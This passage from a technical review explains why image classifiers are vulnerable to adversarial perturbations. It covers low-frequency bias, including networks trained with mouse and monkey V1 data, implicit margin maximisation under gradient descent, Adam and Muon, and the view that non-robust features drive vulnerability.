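In a plain-language article with the same title, Wang (2020) puts the number of such images at about 600. Wang argues that high-frequency patterns happen to correlate with the labels in a finite dataset and that training does nothing to stop a network from using them, without claiming that networks have a built-in bias toward high frequencies.

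Low frequencies still carry most of the usable information. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the low-frequency part of each image, the networks classified between 62% and 77% of complete test images correctly, depending on the frequency cut-off. Networks trained on only the high-frequency part scored 20% at best and otherwise about 10%, which is chance. Both kinds of network fit their training images almost perfectly. The comparison is somewhat biased against high frequencies, because the complete test images contained strong low-frequency content that was absent from the high-frequency training images.

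The design of convolutional networks adds to their reliance on high frequencies. A filter that covers only a few pixels responds to a broad band of frequencies, for the same reason that a very short sound has no definite pitch. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, trained networks with filters from 3 pixels wide up to the full width of the image. The smaller the filters, the more the learned weights and the adversarial perturbations concentrated at high frequencies, and greater depth strengthened this effect. The effect did not appear on two simple datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, where high frequencies help little with the task.

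The training data pull in the opposite direction, as Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, explain mathematically. The Fourier transform turns a convolution into a simple multiplication, one for each frequency. A linear convolutional network therefore amounts to a list of weights, one per frequency. Most training also includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. For a network with a single layer, the weight that training reaches at frequency f is

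v(f) = v₀(f) · τ(f) / (λ + τ(f)).

Here v₀(f) is the weight that would fit the data best without the penalty, τ(f) is the variance of the training images at that frequency, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With λ = 1, a frequency with variance 100 keeps 99% of its weight, one with variance 1 keeps half, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 1%. Because the variance of natural images falls steadily as frequency rises, the network becomes less sensitive to high frequencies. In a network with L layers, the penalty acts on the overall weight raised to the power 2/L. As L grows, the penalty increasingly favours dropping the weaker frequencies altogether.

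Godfrey and colleagues tested three predictions on nonlinear networks: sensitivity should follow the frequency spectrum of the training images, and should follow it more closely with greater depth and with stronger weight decay. They measured how much the output changed when they added a faint wave of each spatial frequency to an image. The predictions mostly held on CIFAR-10 and on ten easy ImageNet classes. Networks trained on images without their lowest frequencies became more sensitive to the middle frequencies. But they also stayed sensitive to the lowest frequencies, and the theory does not explain why.

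The theory explains how a network can inherit the spectrum of its training data, but it does not show that this makes the network robust. Godfrey and colleagues point out that sensitivity measured by gradients is only a small part of robustness. Their predictions could also fail in networks with residual connections (shortcuts between layers), such as the ResNet used in the mouse experiments. Residual connections and the effect of small filters may together explain why the ordinary networks in those experiments were so easy to attack at high frequencies, even though natural images have little variance at those frequencies.

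### Two measures of frequency reliance

Li and colleagues measured frequency reliance in two ways. One was the half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of an adversarial perturbation's power lies. To compute it, they found the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of 1,000 images and took its Fourier transform. A lower value means the attacker had to put more of the perturbation into coarse patterns.

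Frequency is measured in cycles per pixel, so 0.25 means one cycle every four pixels, or 8 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image. Random noise with equal power in every wave has a half-power frequency of about 0.40, because an image can contain many more fine waves than coarse ones. This is well above the middle of the range from 0 to 0.5 along each axis. Compared with this noise, a perturbation favours high frequencies if its half-power frequency is above 0.40 and low frequencies if it is below.

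The other test uses hybrid images instead of an attack. Each hybrid combines the frequencies below a chosen mixing frequency from one picture with the frequencies above it from a picture of a different class, such as the coarse layout of a ship with the fine detail of a frog. When the mixing frequency is very low, nearly everything comes from the frog, and the network usually classifies the hybrid as a frog. As the mixing frequency rises, it classifies the hybrid as a ship more often, and the reversal frequency is the point where the two classifications are equally likely. If the reversal frequency is low, the coarsest part of the ship is enough to make the network favor "ship" over "frog".

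Reversal frequencies are fractions of the highest frequency that the pixel grid can represent along one axis (0.5 cycles per pixel). A reversal frequency of 0.5 therefore equals 0.25 cycles per pixel, and the two measures can't be compared directly. Near the reversal point, the ordinary network assigned about half of the hybrids to neither of the two classes, so the reversal frequency comes from images that are very ambiguous to the network.

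The tests complement each other. Adversarial perturbations show which frequencies change a model's prediction when the image is altered as little as possible, while hybrid images show which frequencies determine the prediction when strong signals at different frequencies conflict.

### What the mouse and monkey data changed

Both measures fell after training with brain data:

| Network | Mean minimum perturbation (L∞, units of 1/255) | Half-power frequency | Reversal frequency |
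|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary | 1.34 | 0.442 | 0.528 |
| ResNet18, mouse data | 3.09 | 0.316 | 0.371 |
| VGG19, ordinary | 1.93 | 0.316 | 0.426 |
| VGG19, monkey data | 2.64 | 0.306 | 0.376 |

The attacks were targeted. For each image, the team chose a wrong class at random in advance, and the perturbation had to produce that class. This usually takes a larger change than producing any wrong answer, which is another reason not to compare the figures with the 2019 medians.

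With mouse data, the half-power frequency on a 32-pixel image fell from about 14 cycles per image to 10, which took it from above the value for random noise to below it. The reversal frequency fell from about 8 cycles to 6. These shifts are substantial, but the network was still sensitive to detail, since half of the perturbation's power lay above 10 cycles per image, which is fairly fine for an image this small.

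Li and colleagues traced the shift to the mouse recordings. They broke down the mouse similarity table into components, each a pattern of variation across the images, and found that 204 components accounted for more than 90% of its variance. They then approximated each component as a weighted sum of pixel values. For the strongest components, the weights formed broad, low-frequency patches of light and dark. The approximation worked well only for these components, so the weaker ones may carry information that spatial frequency doesn't capture.

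The monkey result fits this view less well. The half-power frequency fell by only 0.010, less than the reported standard deviations of the two values (0.034 and 0.020), while the minimum perturbation rose by 37%. The hybrid images showed a clearer shift, from 0.426 to 0.376, about a third as large as the shift with mouse data. Li and colleagues describe the monkey effect as statistically significant but much weaker, and suggest that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency. They cite Safarani and colleagues' finding that the monkey-trained network emphasised the important regions of an image.

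The table also shows that the half-power frequency does not determine robustness on its own. The mouse-trained ResNet18 and the ordinary VGG19 both have a half-power frequency of 0.316, but their minimum perturbations differ by 60%. Because the two networks had different designs and classified different datasets, the comparison can't rule out the explanation, but it does show that the half-power frequency is of limited use for comparing robustness across networks.

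### A prediction from physiology

If networks inherit their frequency preference from the cortex, the size of the shift should depend on the animal. Physiologists describe a neuron's preferred frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle. Li and colleagues took published values of 0.04 for mouse V1 and 2.43 for monkey V1. A network has no visual angle, only an image, so they converted these values into cycles per image. The photographs covered about 67.5 degrees of the mouse's visual field and about 6.7 degrees of the monkey's:

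0.04 × 67.5 = 2.7 cycles per image (mouse)
2.43 × 6.7 = 16.3 cycles per image (monkey).

Relative to the size of the picture, monkey neurons thus prefer detail about six times as fine as mouse neurons do. Mouse data should therefore shift a network further towards low frequencies than monkey data and, if relying on low frequencies protects the network, make it more robust. The networks in the table show both effects.

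This helps explain why data from an animal with much poorer eyesight could produce the larger gain. But the evidence is a single comparison between two animals, which the team made after seeing the results. Varying the size of the photographs would be a stronger test. Showing monkeys the same pictures at a sixth of the size would lower their neurons' preferred frequency to about 2.7 cycles per image. If the explanation is right, the resulting data would affect a network much as mouse data do.

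Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, asked whether individual units in adversarially trained networks had become more like V1 neurons, even though the training used no brain data. They showed the networks small striped patches in ten orientations, ten spatial frequencies and ten phases. In the layer that best predicted real V1 responses, they recorded the spatial frequency at which each unit responded most strongly.

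They then compared the distribution of preferred frequencies with the one physiologists had measured in macaques, using a score that is higher for more similar distributions. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.763 to 0.817 in a ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 in a ResNet-18. These changes are modest, since repeated measurements of the same network varied by 0.03 to 0.04. Even the robust networks had many units that preferred the highest frequency tested, 56 cycles per image, but few macaque neurons prefer frequencies that high.

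Kong and colleagues also examined how the variance of the responses is spread over principal components, the independent patterns of activity ranked from strongest to weakest. In mouse and macaque V1, the variance of the n-th component falls roughly as 1/n^α, with α at about 1. The weaker components carry finer detail. According to an earlier theory, when α is below 1, a tiny change in the image can cause an arbitrarily large change in the response. Adversarial training raised α in both networks, but it remained much less than 1. So fine detail accounts for somewhat less of the activity in robust networks than in ordinary ones, though still far more than in the cortex. Both findings fit the low-frequency explanation, but they show only that robustness and V1-like tuning occur together, not which produces the other.

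### Robust networks trained without brain data

If low frequencies are a general source of robustness, networks that became robust in other ways should rely on them too. Li and colleagues tested this on 17 CIFAR-10 networks, most of which they downloaded from RobustBench. They used the same 1,000 images and the same target classes for every network:

| Type of network | Number | Clean accuracy | Mean minimum perturbation (L∞, units of 1/255) |
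|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 93.8–95.0% | 1.03–1.75 |
| Trained for robustness to corruptions | 2 | 94.8% and 95.8% | 3.53 and 1.52 |
| Adversarially trained | 7 | 88.3–92.2% | 15.3–18.5 |
| Fixed blur layer | 1 | 90.7% | 2.30 |
| Fixed PCA layer | 1 | 89.9% | 2.69 |

Every network in the four robust groups had a lower half-power frequency than the ordinary networks. Across all 17 networks, those with lower half-power frequencies tended to have larger minimum perturbations. All the robust networks also showed a stronger low-frequency bias on the hybrid images. Ten ImageNet networks showed the same relation between half-power frequency and minimum perturbation.

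Other teams have seen the same pattern in perturbations. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compared ordinary and robust ResNet18 models on several datasets, with 2,000 test images per comparison. Perturbations against the robust models tended towards low frequencies. The ordinary models used both low and high frequencies, in proportions that depended on the dataset. *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks* calls it the "commonly accepted hypothesis" that adversarially trained models need low-frequency features.

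The correlation is weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of networks, because much of it comes from the gap between two clusters. The adversarially trained networks all have minimum perturbations above 15, and no other network exceeds 4. Adversarial training could raise robustness and lower the half-power frequency separately. The survey is good evidence that robust networks rely on low frequencies, but it doesn't show how much of their robustness comes from doing so.

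Because the attacks were similar, the survey is also a fairer comparison for the mouse-trained network than the 2019 figure. The mouse-trained network's 3.09 is less than a fifth of the average of about 17 for the adversarially trained networks, although it classified greyscale images and they classified colour ones.

### Blurring the input

Li and colleagues built the last two networks in the table to rely on low frequencies by design. Each is a ResNet18 with a fixed layer in front. In the blur model, this layer replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 1.5 pixels. A wave with a frequency of f cycles per pixel passes through with its amplitude multiplied by

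exp(−2π²σ²f²).

At 0.1 cycles per pixel (about 3 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image), about 64% of the amplitude survives. At 0.25 cycles per pixel (8 cycles), only 6% survives. An attacker who uses the finer wave must make it about 16 times as strong as it would need to be without this loss to deliver the same signal to the rest of the network.

In principle, training could undo this by making the later weights 16 times as large. The formula of Godfrey and colleagues suggests why it doesn't. Multiplying the amplitude by 0.06 multiplies the variance by about 0.004. With λ = 1 and an original variance of 10, the network's overall sensitivity to a frequency, measured at the original image, would be 91% of its value without weight decay if there were no blur, but only about 4% with the blur. The formula strictly applies only to a linear network with one layer, but weight decay should also limit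 the amplification of faint signals in deeper networks.

The PCA model uses principal component analysis to find the 512 directions in which the training images vary most. Its fixed layer keeps only the part of each input that lies along these directions. For natural images, the directions closely resemble the waves of the Fourier transform, and the variance along them usually falls as frequency rises, so the layer keeps mostly low frequencies. Unlike the blur, it completely removes any part of a perturbation that lies outside these directions.

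Both models were harder to attack than all six ordinary networks, but their accuracy on clean images was roughly three to five percentage points lower. On ImageNet, a blur with σ = 3 pixels raised the mean minimum perturbation from 0.45/255 to 2.11/255 and lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 71.9%.

Filtering an input can make a model appear more robust than it is. Wang found that removing high frequencies from images before classification stopped most attacks, but regarded this as gradient masking. This concern is less serious for the blur and PCA models because their filtering layers are linear, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through them. Li and colleagues computed these gradients, ran both PGD and the gradient-based boundary attack, and kept the smallest perturbation that either attack found for each image.

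Blurring alone does not account for the size of the mouse effect. Over five training runs, the blur model had an average half-power frequency of 0.181 and a reversal frequency of 0.241, both far lower than the mouse-trained network's 0.316 and 0.371. If low-frequency reliance explained the whole gain, the blur model should be much more robust, but its minimum perturbation was smaller, at 2.30/255 compared with 3.09/255. The difference between colour and greyscale images makes the comparison inexact, but it suggests that the mouse data also contribute something else.

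Li and colleagues write that simple filtering gave robustness "on par" with the other robust methods. Against adversarial attacks, filtering matched only the networks trained on corruptions. Adversarially trained networks tolerated perturbations about seven times as large.

Wang and colleagues had already found that an ordinary network can be given a low-frequency trait of robust networks and still not be robust. The first-layer filters of their adversarially trained network were smoother than those of an ordinary one, meaning that neighbouring weights were more alike. Smooth filters pass fewer high frequencies. Wang and colleagues then smoothed the filters of a trained ordinary network by mixing each weight with its neighbours. This raised its accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) from 0.3% to 8.6%, compared with 40.3% for the adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy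 fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, probably in part because the later layers had learned to work with the original filters. They concluded that high frequencies are one of several causes of adversarial vulnerability.

Shao and colleagues obtained only modest gains when they imposed a low-frequency bias through the training images, and they note that a Gaussian blur also lets some middle frequencies through. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, had more success with a penalty that pushes a classifier's gradients towards low frequencies, though the classifier then did worse on low-frequency corruptions.

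### The limits that Li and colleagues acknowledge

Too strong a preference for low frequencies can reduce robustness. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with blurs from σ = 1 to σ = 3 pixels and found that accuracy on corrupted images was highest at an intermediate level. They found the same pattern on ImageNet. Heavy blurring removes information that the network needs to tell classes apart, so even on this view robustness depends on a suitable range of frequencies.

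The explanation also fits small images better than large ones. On CIFAR-10, most of the networks the team surveyed lay close to the curve traced by the blurred networks, so their reversal frequency predicted their accuracy on corrupted images fairly well. The ImageNet networks lay further from the corresponding curve. The two adversarially trained ImageNet networks were worse on corruptions than the ordinary one despite their lower reversal frequencies, probably because their clean accuracy was so low. The team suggests that some robust features of larger images may not be entirely low-frequency. The discrepancy may also be partly due to the method, since the team trained the blurred CIFAR-10 networks from scratch but made the ImageNet ones by adding a blur to an existing network and training it further.

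In their abstract, Li and colleagues attribute the gain from brain data "partly" to low frequencies, but in their discussion they say "mainly". The evidence supports "partly", especially for the monkey data. They also conclude that matching human robustness will take a better principle than a preference for low frequencies.

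## The view that clean training already maximises a margin

The low-frequency account concerns the evidence a network uses. Another explanation is that the training algorithm's implicit bias already keeps the decision boundary far from the training images, which has been proved for linear classifiers.

### The linear case

A linear classifier with weights w and offset b labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score w·x + b. If y is the correct label, then y(w·x + b) is positive whenever the classifier is right. The training data are separable if some w and b classify every example correctly.

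Usually many classifiers label every training example correctly. The maximally robust one tolerates the largest perturbation size ε on all the examples at once. Adversarial training requires choosing ε beforehand, whereas here ε is part of the solution. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) adapts a result from a textbook by Ben-Tal and colleagues to show that this classifier also has the largest margin and the smallest weights.

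The proof is short. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The most that an attacker can change it with a perturbation of size 1 is the dual norm of the weights:

‖w‖* = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of one unit can move every coordinate by one unit in the harmful direction, so the damage is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm of w. An attacker with an L1 budget of one unit must divide that unit among the coordinates. The best attack puts it all on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the damage is the L∞ norm of w. With an L2 budget, the best attack pushes along w, and the damage is the L2 norm of w because L2 is its own dual norm.

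A correctly classified example therefore stays correctly classified under any perturbation smaller than y(w·x + b)/‖w‖*. The smallest of these values over the training set is the margin, so maximising the margin maximises robustness. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change a classifier's predictions, so we can rescale every classifier until the smallest value of y(w·x + b) is 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖*, which is largest when the weights are smallest in the dual norm.

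Suppose the training set has two points, (2, 1) labelled plus and (−2, −1) labelled minus. Here are three classifiers, all with b = 0, and the largest perturbation each can tolerate:

| Weights | L2 radius | L∞ radius | L1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | **2.24** | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 2.12 | 1.5 | **3** |

The bold figure in each column is the best that any linear classifier can achieve. All three classifiers give the first point a score of 1 and the second a score of −1, so they have the same training loss even though they differ in robustness.

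### How the algorithm determines the norm

The usual classification losses never reach zero. Once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training increases their length without limit. Their direction, which alone determines the predicted classes, converges.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that each steepest descent algorithm converges in direction to the classifier with the smallest weights, measured in the same norm the algorithm uses to measure its steps. These algorithms lower the loss as fast as possible for a step of a given size. Gradient descent uses the L2 norm. Coordinate descent uses L1 and changes only the weight with the largest gradient. Sign gradient descent uses L∞ and changes every weight by the same amount.

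Faghri and colleagues combined this with the equivalence above. On clean, separable data, gradient descent converges to the linear classifier most robust to L2 perturbations, coordinate descent to the one most robust to L∞ perturbations, and sign gradient descent to the one most robust to L1 perturbations.

The two-point example shows this. If the weights start at zero, the loss falls fastest along (2, 1). Gradient descent moves in that direction and ends up with weights proportional to (0.4, 0.2). Coordinate descent changes only the first weight, so its weights end up proportional to (0.5, 0). Sign gradient descent raises both weights equally, so its weights end up proportional to (1/3, 1/3).

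In simulations with more dimensions than examples, each algorithm was the most robust of the three against its own type of attack, and the differences grew with the ratio of dimensions to examples. Adding a very small penalty on the corresponding norm of the weights had the same effect as choosing the algorithm.

The guarantee covers only the training examples, and it depends on those examples being separable. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, if the training set contained only the average cat and the average dog, gradient descent would weight the low-frequency feature ten times as heavily as the high-frequency one, and an attacker would need a change of about 10 to fool the classifier. In a very large training set, a few cats and dogs overlap and no line separates them. Gradient descent then settles near the most accurate classifier, which relies mainly on the high-frequency feature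 and is much easier to fool. Large neural networks usually fit their training images perfectly, so separability is rarely an obstacle to applying the guarantee to them, but their nonlinearity is.

### Convolution moves the protection to the Fourier domain

The network's architecture also affects which perturbations it resists. A linear convolutional network computes the same kind of score as a linear classifier, but gradient descent adjusts its filters rather than w directly. With two layers, gradient descent converges to the classifier whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest L1 norm. By the same duality, Faghri and colleagues show that this classifier is the most robust to perturbations that can use every frequency at once but whose Fourier coefficients each have magnitude at most ε.

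This guarantee protects much better against some changes than others. In a signal of 1,024 numbers, changing one number by 1 produces a coefficient of about 0.03 at every frequency. A single wave of the same L2 length has coefficients of about 0.71. The largest change to one number that the guarantee covers is therefore about 23 times as large as the largest single wave it covers.

The linear theorem doesn't favour low frequencies over high ones, however, so it can't by itself explain the advantage of low-frequency networks. In their illustrations on an ordinary deep CIFAR-10 network, Faghri and colleagues limited perturbation coefficients to 8/255, but they had to raise the limit to 50/255 before an attack restricted to low frequencies succeeded, a difference the theorem doesn't predict.

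### The limit may be out of reach

These theorems describe what happens if training continues forever. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) worked out how long training takes to get close to that outcome in a very small case. Their network has two ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. It is trained on two examples, the number −1 labelled minus and the number 1 labelled plus. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each example.

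Gradient descent converges to that boundary, but slowly. The learned boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights, and whose denominator grows as the logarithm of the number of steps, t, so the remaining error shrinks as 1/ln(t). With the standard initialisation, the learned boundary starts at exactly 0, moves away early in training, and then slowly returns towards it.

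In about a tenth of the simulated runs that learned the task, the numerator settled above 1. In those runs, the denominator would have to reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position, which would take something like 10⁴³ steps. Linear classifiers converge at the same logarithmic rate, so even where the theorem holds, a network trained for a normal length of time may be well short of the maximally robust solution.

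### Networks that generalise well but remain fragile

For nonlinear networks, the solution that training approaches may be fragile. The closest counterpart of the linear theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Many ReLU networks have this property. Lyu and Li, followed by Ji and Telgarsky, studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that once the network classifies all the training examples correctly, the direction of its weights converges to a KKT point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be optimal.

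So training still tends towards small weights. In a linear classifier, small weights keep the boundary far from the examples, because the weights alone determine how much a perturbation can change the score. In a network with several layers, the response to a perturbation also depends on which neurons are active and how their effects add up.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show how vulnerable a network trained this way can be. They consider m training examples in d dimensions, each of length √d and all nearly at right angles to one another. One such case has 2,500 perpendicular examples in 10,000 dimensions, half of them labelled plus, with any two about 141 apart. A two-layer ReLU network with one neuron per example, active only near that example, can classify them all so that changing any answer takes a perturbation of about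 25 or more. With the best linear classifier, a perturbation of √(d/m) = 2 is enough, because an attacker can push along all 2,500 examples at once.

Gradient flow does not find the robust network. Vardi and colleagues prove that at every KKT point, a perturbation of size √(d/m), up to a constant factor, is enough to change the network's predictions, just as it is for the linear classifier. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, changes the predicted class of every training example. It depends only on the data, so it works on a two-layer ReLU network of any width that gradient flow might reach.

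The proof assumes that there are fewer examples than dimensions, or at least that few examples lie exactly at the margin. In experiments, the same perturbation still flipped the predictions for almost all the examples when there were many more examples than dimensions. The theorem also doesn't cover new examples.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, with centres nearly at right angles, and the training set can contain many examples from each cluster. They prove that gradient flow reaches a network that classifies new examples accurately, but that a perturbation on the order of √(d/k) changes its classification of nearly all of them. Because the network is accurate on new examples, this fragility is not a side effect of overfitting. They also prove that another network exists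 that tolerates perturbations of at least √d/8. With about √d clusters, the two sizes are roughly d^(1/4) and √d, which in 10,000 dimensions are 10 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

If the clusters are tight, even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is accurate and far more robust than the trained network. The network stays sensitive to the directions of all the clusters at once. One proposed explanation is that it fails to learn features separately. A different activation function may help. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that such a change can lead gradient flow to robust solutions on clustered data.

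The theorems refute the general argument that training maximises a margin and must therefore produce a robust network. They don't establish why real networks are fragile, because photographs don't form clusters that are nearly perpendicular, and image networks have many more than two layers.

### Adam and Muon

Most of these results concern plain gradient descent, but many networks are trained with Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon, a newer algorithm, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and gives all independent components of the gradient the same strength.

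Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extended the KKT result to all steepest-descent algorithms on homogeneous networks, each with its own norm. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, then extended it to Adam and Muon, provided the learning rate decays quickly enough. Adam maximises the margin relative to the L∞ norm of the weights, and Muon relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer (the most that layer can stretch an input). The paper leaves open, among other questions, what this means for adversarial robustness.

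In this work, the "L∞" in "L∞ margin" is the norm that measures the size of the weights, so maximising this margin in a linear classifier protects against L1 perturbations, not the L∞ perturbations of the usual benchmarks. Tsilivis and colleagues name margins after the dual norm instead, so they describe the same linear result for Adam as maximising the L1 margin.

*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that the result for Adam changes under common learning-rate schedules, in which the rate stays constant or decays slowly. In networks with more than two layers, a constant rate makes the loss fall so fast that the large gradients from early training dominate Adam's running average. The relative scaling of the weights then freezes at values that depend on where training started. Adam still maximises an L2 margin, but with a different weighting in each run. For deep linear networks,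 Gronich and Vardi prove that no single norm describes all runs, so even in this simple case we cannot name one type of perturbation that Adam generally protects against.

The solution Muon reaches also depends on how it is implemented. The standard version adds a constant of 10⁻⁷ when it rescales the gradient, to avoid dividing by zero, and approximates the equal strengths with a few steps of arithmetic. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that on linear problems this version reaches the same L2 solution as gradient descent, because its update becomes nearly proportional to the gradient once the gradients are much smaller than the constant. In their matrix version of the two-point example, exact Muon gives two weights of 1/3, while gradient descent gives 0.4 and 0.2. Gradients that small may only occur very late in training, so the result may not apply to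 networks that stop earlier.

Experiments suggest that the choice of training algorithm affects robustness to corruptions. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on ImageNet with Muon, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (the usual small-batch version of gradient descent), keeping the architecture and training budget the same. The Muon networks were more accurate on ImageNet-C than the others. Linear classifiers fitted to their individual layers also showed larger score differences between the correct class and the other classes at nearly every layer. This fits the margin view, but a larger score difference puts an image farther from the boundary only if the score is no more sensitive to changes in the image. The study also concerns corruptions, so it doesn't show that Muon makes networks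 harder to attack.

### What the view can explain about brain data

The mouse similarity penalty raised the median minimum perturbation in the L2 norm, which suggests that ordinary training had not already found the network most robust to L2 perturbations. This doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which concerns the most vulnerable training example, because the median is over test images. But adversarial training produces far more robust networks with similar architectures, so ordinary deep networks are very unlikely to be close to maximum robustness. The algorithm's implicit bias also can't explain why the correct mouse table helped more than the shuffled one, since training was otherwise the same.

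In the linear theory, a tiny penalty is enough to determine which of the many perfect classifiers training reaches. The mouse penalty might likewise lead training to a more robust network among those that fit the images. However, the theorem requires a penalty on a norm of the weights, with a coefficient that shrinks towards zero. The mouse penalty acts on the network's responses, and its coefficient was large.

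The mouse penalty improved protection in both the L∞ and L2 norms. In the two-point example, by contrast, going from gradient descent's weights to coordinate descent's raises the L∞ radius but lowers the L2 radius.

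## The view that robustness comes from learning features separately

The networks that Frei and colleagues analysed are fragile because they respond to the directions of many clusters at once. Another explanation of how clean training can improve robustness starts from this kind of fragility. Training on class labels rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the class, even one that a small change can destroy, but not for keeping patterns separate. An extra signal about the same clean images, such as a finer label or a brain recording, could change which patterns the network learns and whether it learns them separately.

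### Predictive features that a small change can reverse

The idea goes back to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the dataset. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature's usefulness is the average of y·f(x). A useful feature is also robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

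E[ min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

The earlier example of cats and dogs has one feature of each kind. After scaling, the low-frequency and high-frequency features both have a usefulness of 0.89. If an attacker can change each image by a length of 2, the low-frequency feature's usefulness falls to 0.72. The high-frequency feature is useful but non-robust, because its usefulness falls to −0.89 under the same attack, which means it now indicates the wrong animal.

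Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features by building new training sets from CIFAR-10. For one set, they recorded how the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to each training image, then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced the same response. The resulting images contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A new network trained on them without adversarial training was accurate on the original test images and far more robust than usual. When the team built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

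So ordinary training can produce a robust network if the training images contain mostly robust features. But the robustness in this experiment originally came from adversarial training, and the new network acquired it through the images. Safarani and colleagues' control transferred robustness in a similar way.

The team's other training sets show that non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. They added a small adversarial perturbation to each image so that an ordinary network gave a chosen wrong answer, and then used that wrong answer as the label. To a person, every image in the set looks mislabelled. A network trained on these images nevertheless classified many of the original test images correctly:

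| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, the same wrong label for all images of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because the visible features there lead to wrong answers on the test set. If every dog is labeled "cat", for example, the network learns to answer "cat" from the visible features of a dog. Its correct answers must therefore come from the perturbations. The middle row is slightly harder to interpret because, with random labels, a little information from the visible features can leak into the perturbed images.

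Adversarial examples may not all work this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention perturbations built by Nakkiran that fool a network but can't be used to train a good one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. Training that changes which features a network learns might not remove them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are. It argues that if they are as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

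Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training changes in a simple case where each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Ordinary training learns the true variance s of each feature. Adversarial training against L2 attacks learns a larger value,

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. With λ = 1, the variances of 25 and 0.25 in the cat and dog example become about 27 and 1.6. The classifier's weights are then 0.37 for the low-frequency feature and 0.61 for the high-frequency one, instead of 0.4 and 4, and the change needed to fool it about a typical cat grows from 2 to about 6.

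On this view, adversarial training imposes a prior against relying on features that vary little. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that models will be both robust and interpretable only if training explicitly includes human priors. Brain recordings could be one source of such a prior, but this theory doesn't explain how responses to clean images would convey it.

### One neuron for a whole class

A more precise version of the explanation concerns how a network combines its features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a network could become fragile by combining useful features poorly.

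Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied this in a model where each class contains hidden subclasses. The class "animal" might contain cats, frogs and birds, but each image is labelled only "animal" or "vehicle". The K subclasses have centres μ₁, …, μ_K, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the images are scattered closely around these centres. A network can use the subclasses in two ways.

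A feature-averaging network has in effect one neuron for each class. Each neuron points in the average direction of its class's subclasses, so its response is the sum of the image's coordinates along all their centres, with negative totals set to zero. A separate-feature network has at least one neuron for each subclass. Min and Vidal give these neurons a modified activation function, which raises the ReLU output to a power p and rescales it by the length of the neuron's weights. With p = 3, a response of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001 and a response of 1 stays the same.

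Both networks classify clean images almost perfectly when the scatter is small. Suppose K = 100, with 50 subclasses in each class, and an image lies exactly at one subclass centre. Its coordinate along that centre is 1, and its coordinates along the other 99 are 0. An attacker lowers all 50 coordinates of the image's own class by 0.01 and raises the 50 coordinates of the other class by 0.01. This change has length √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1.

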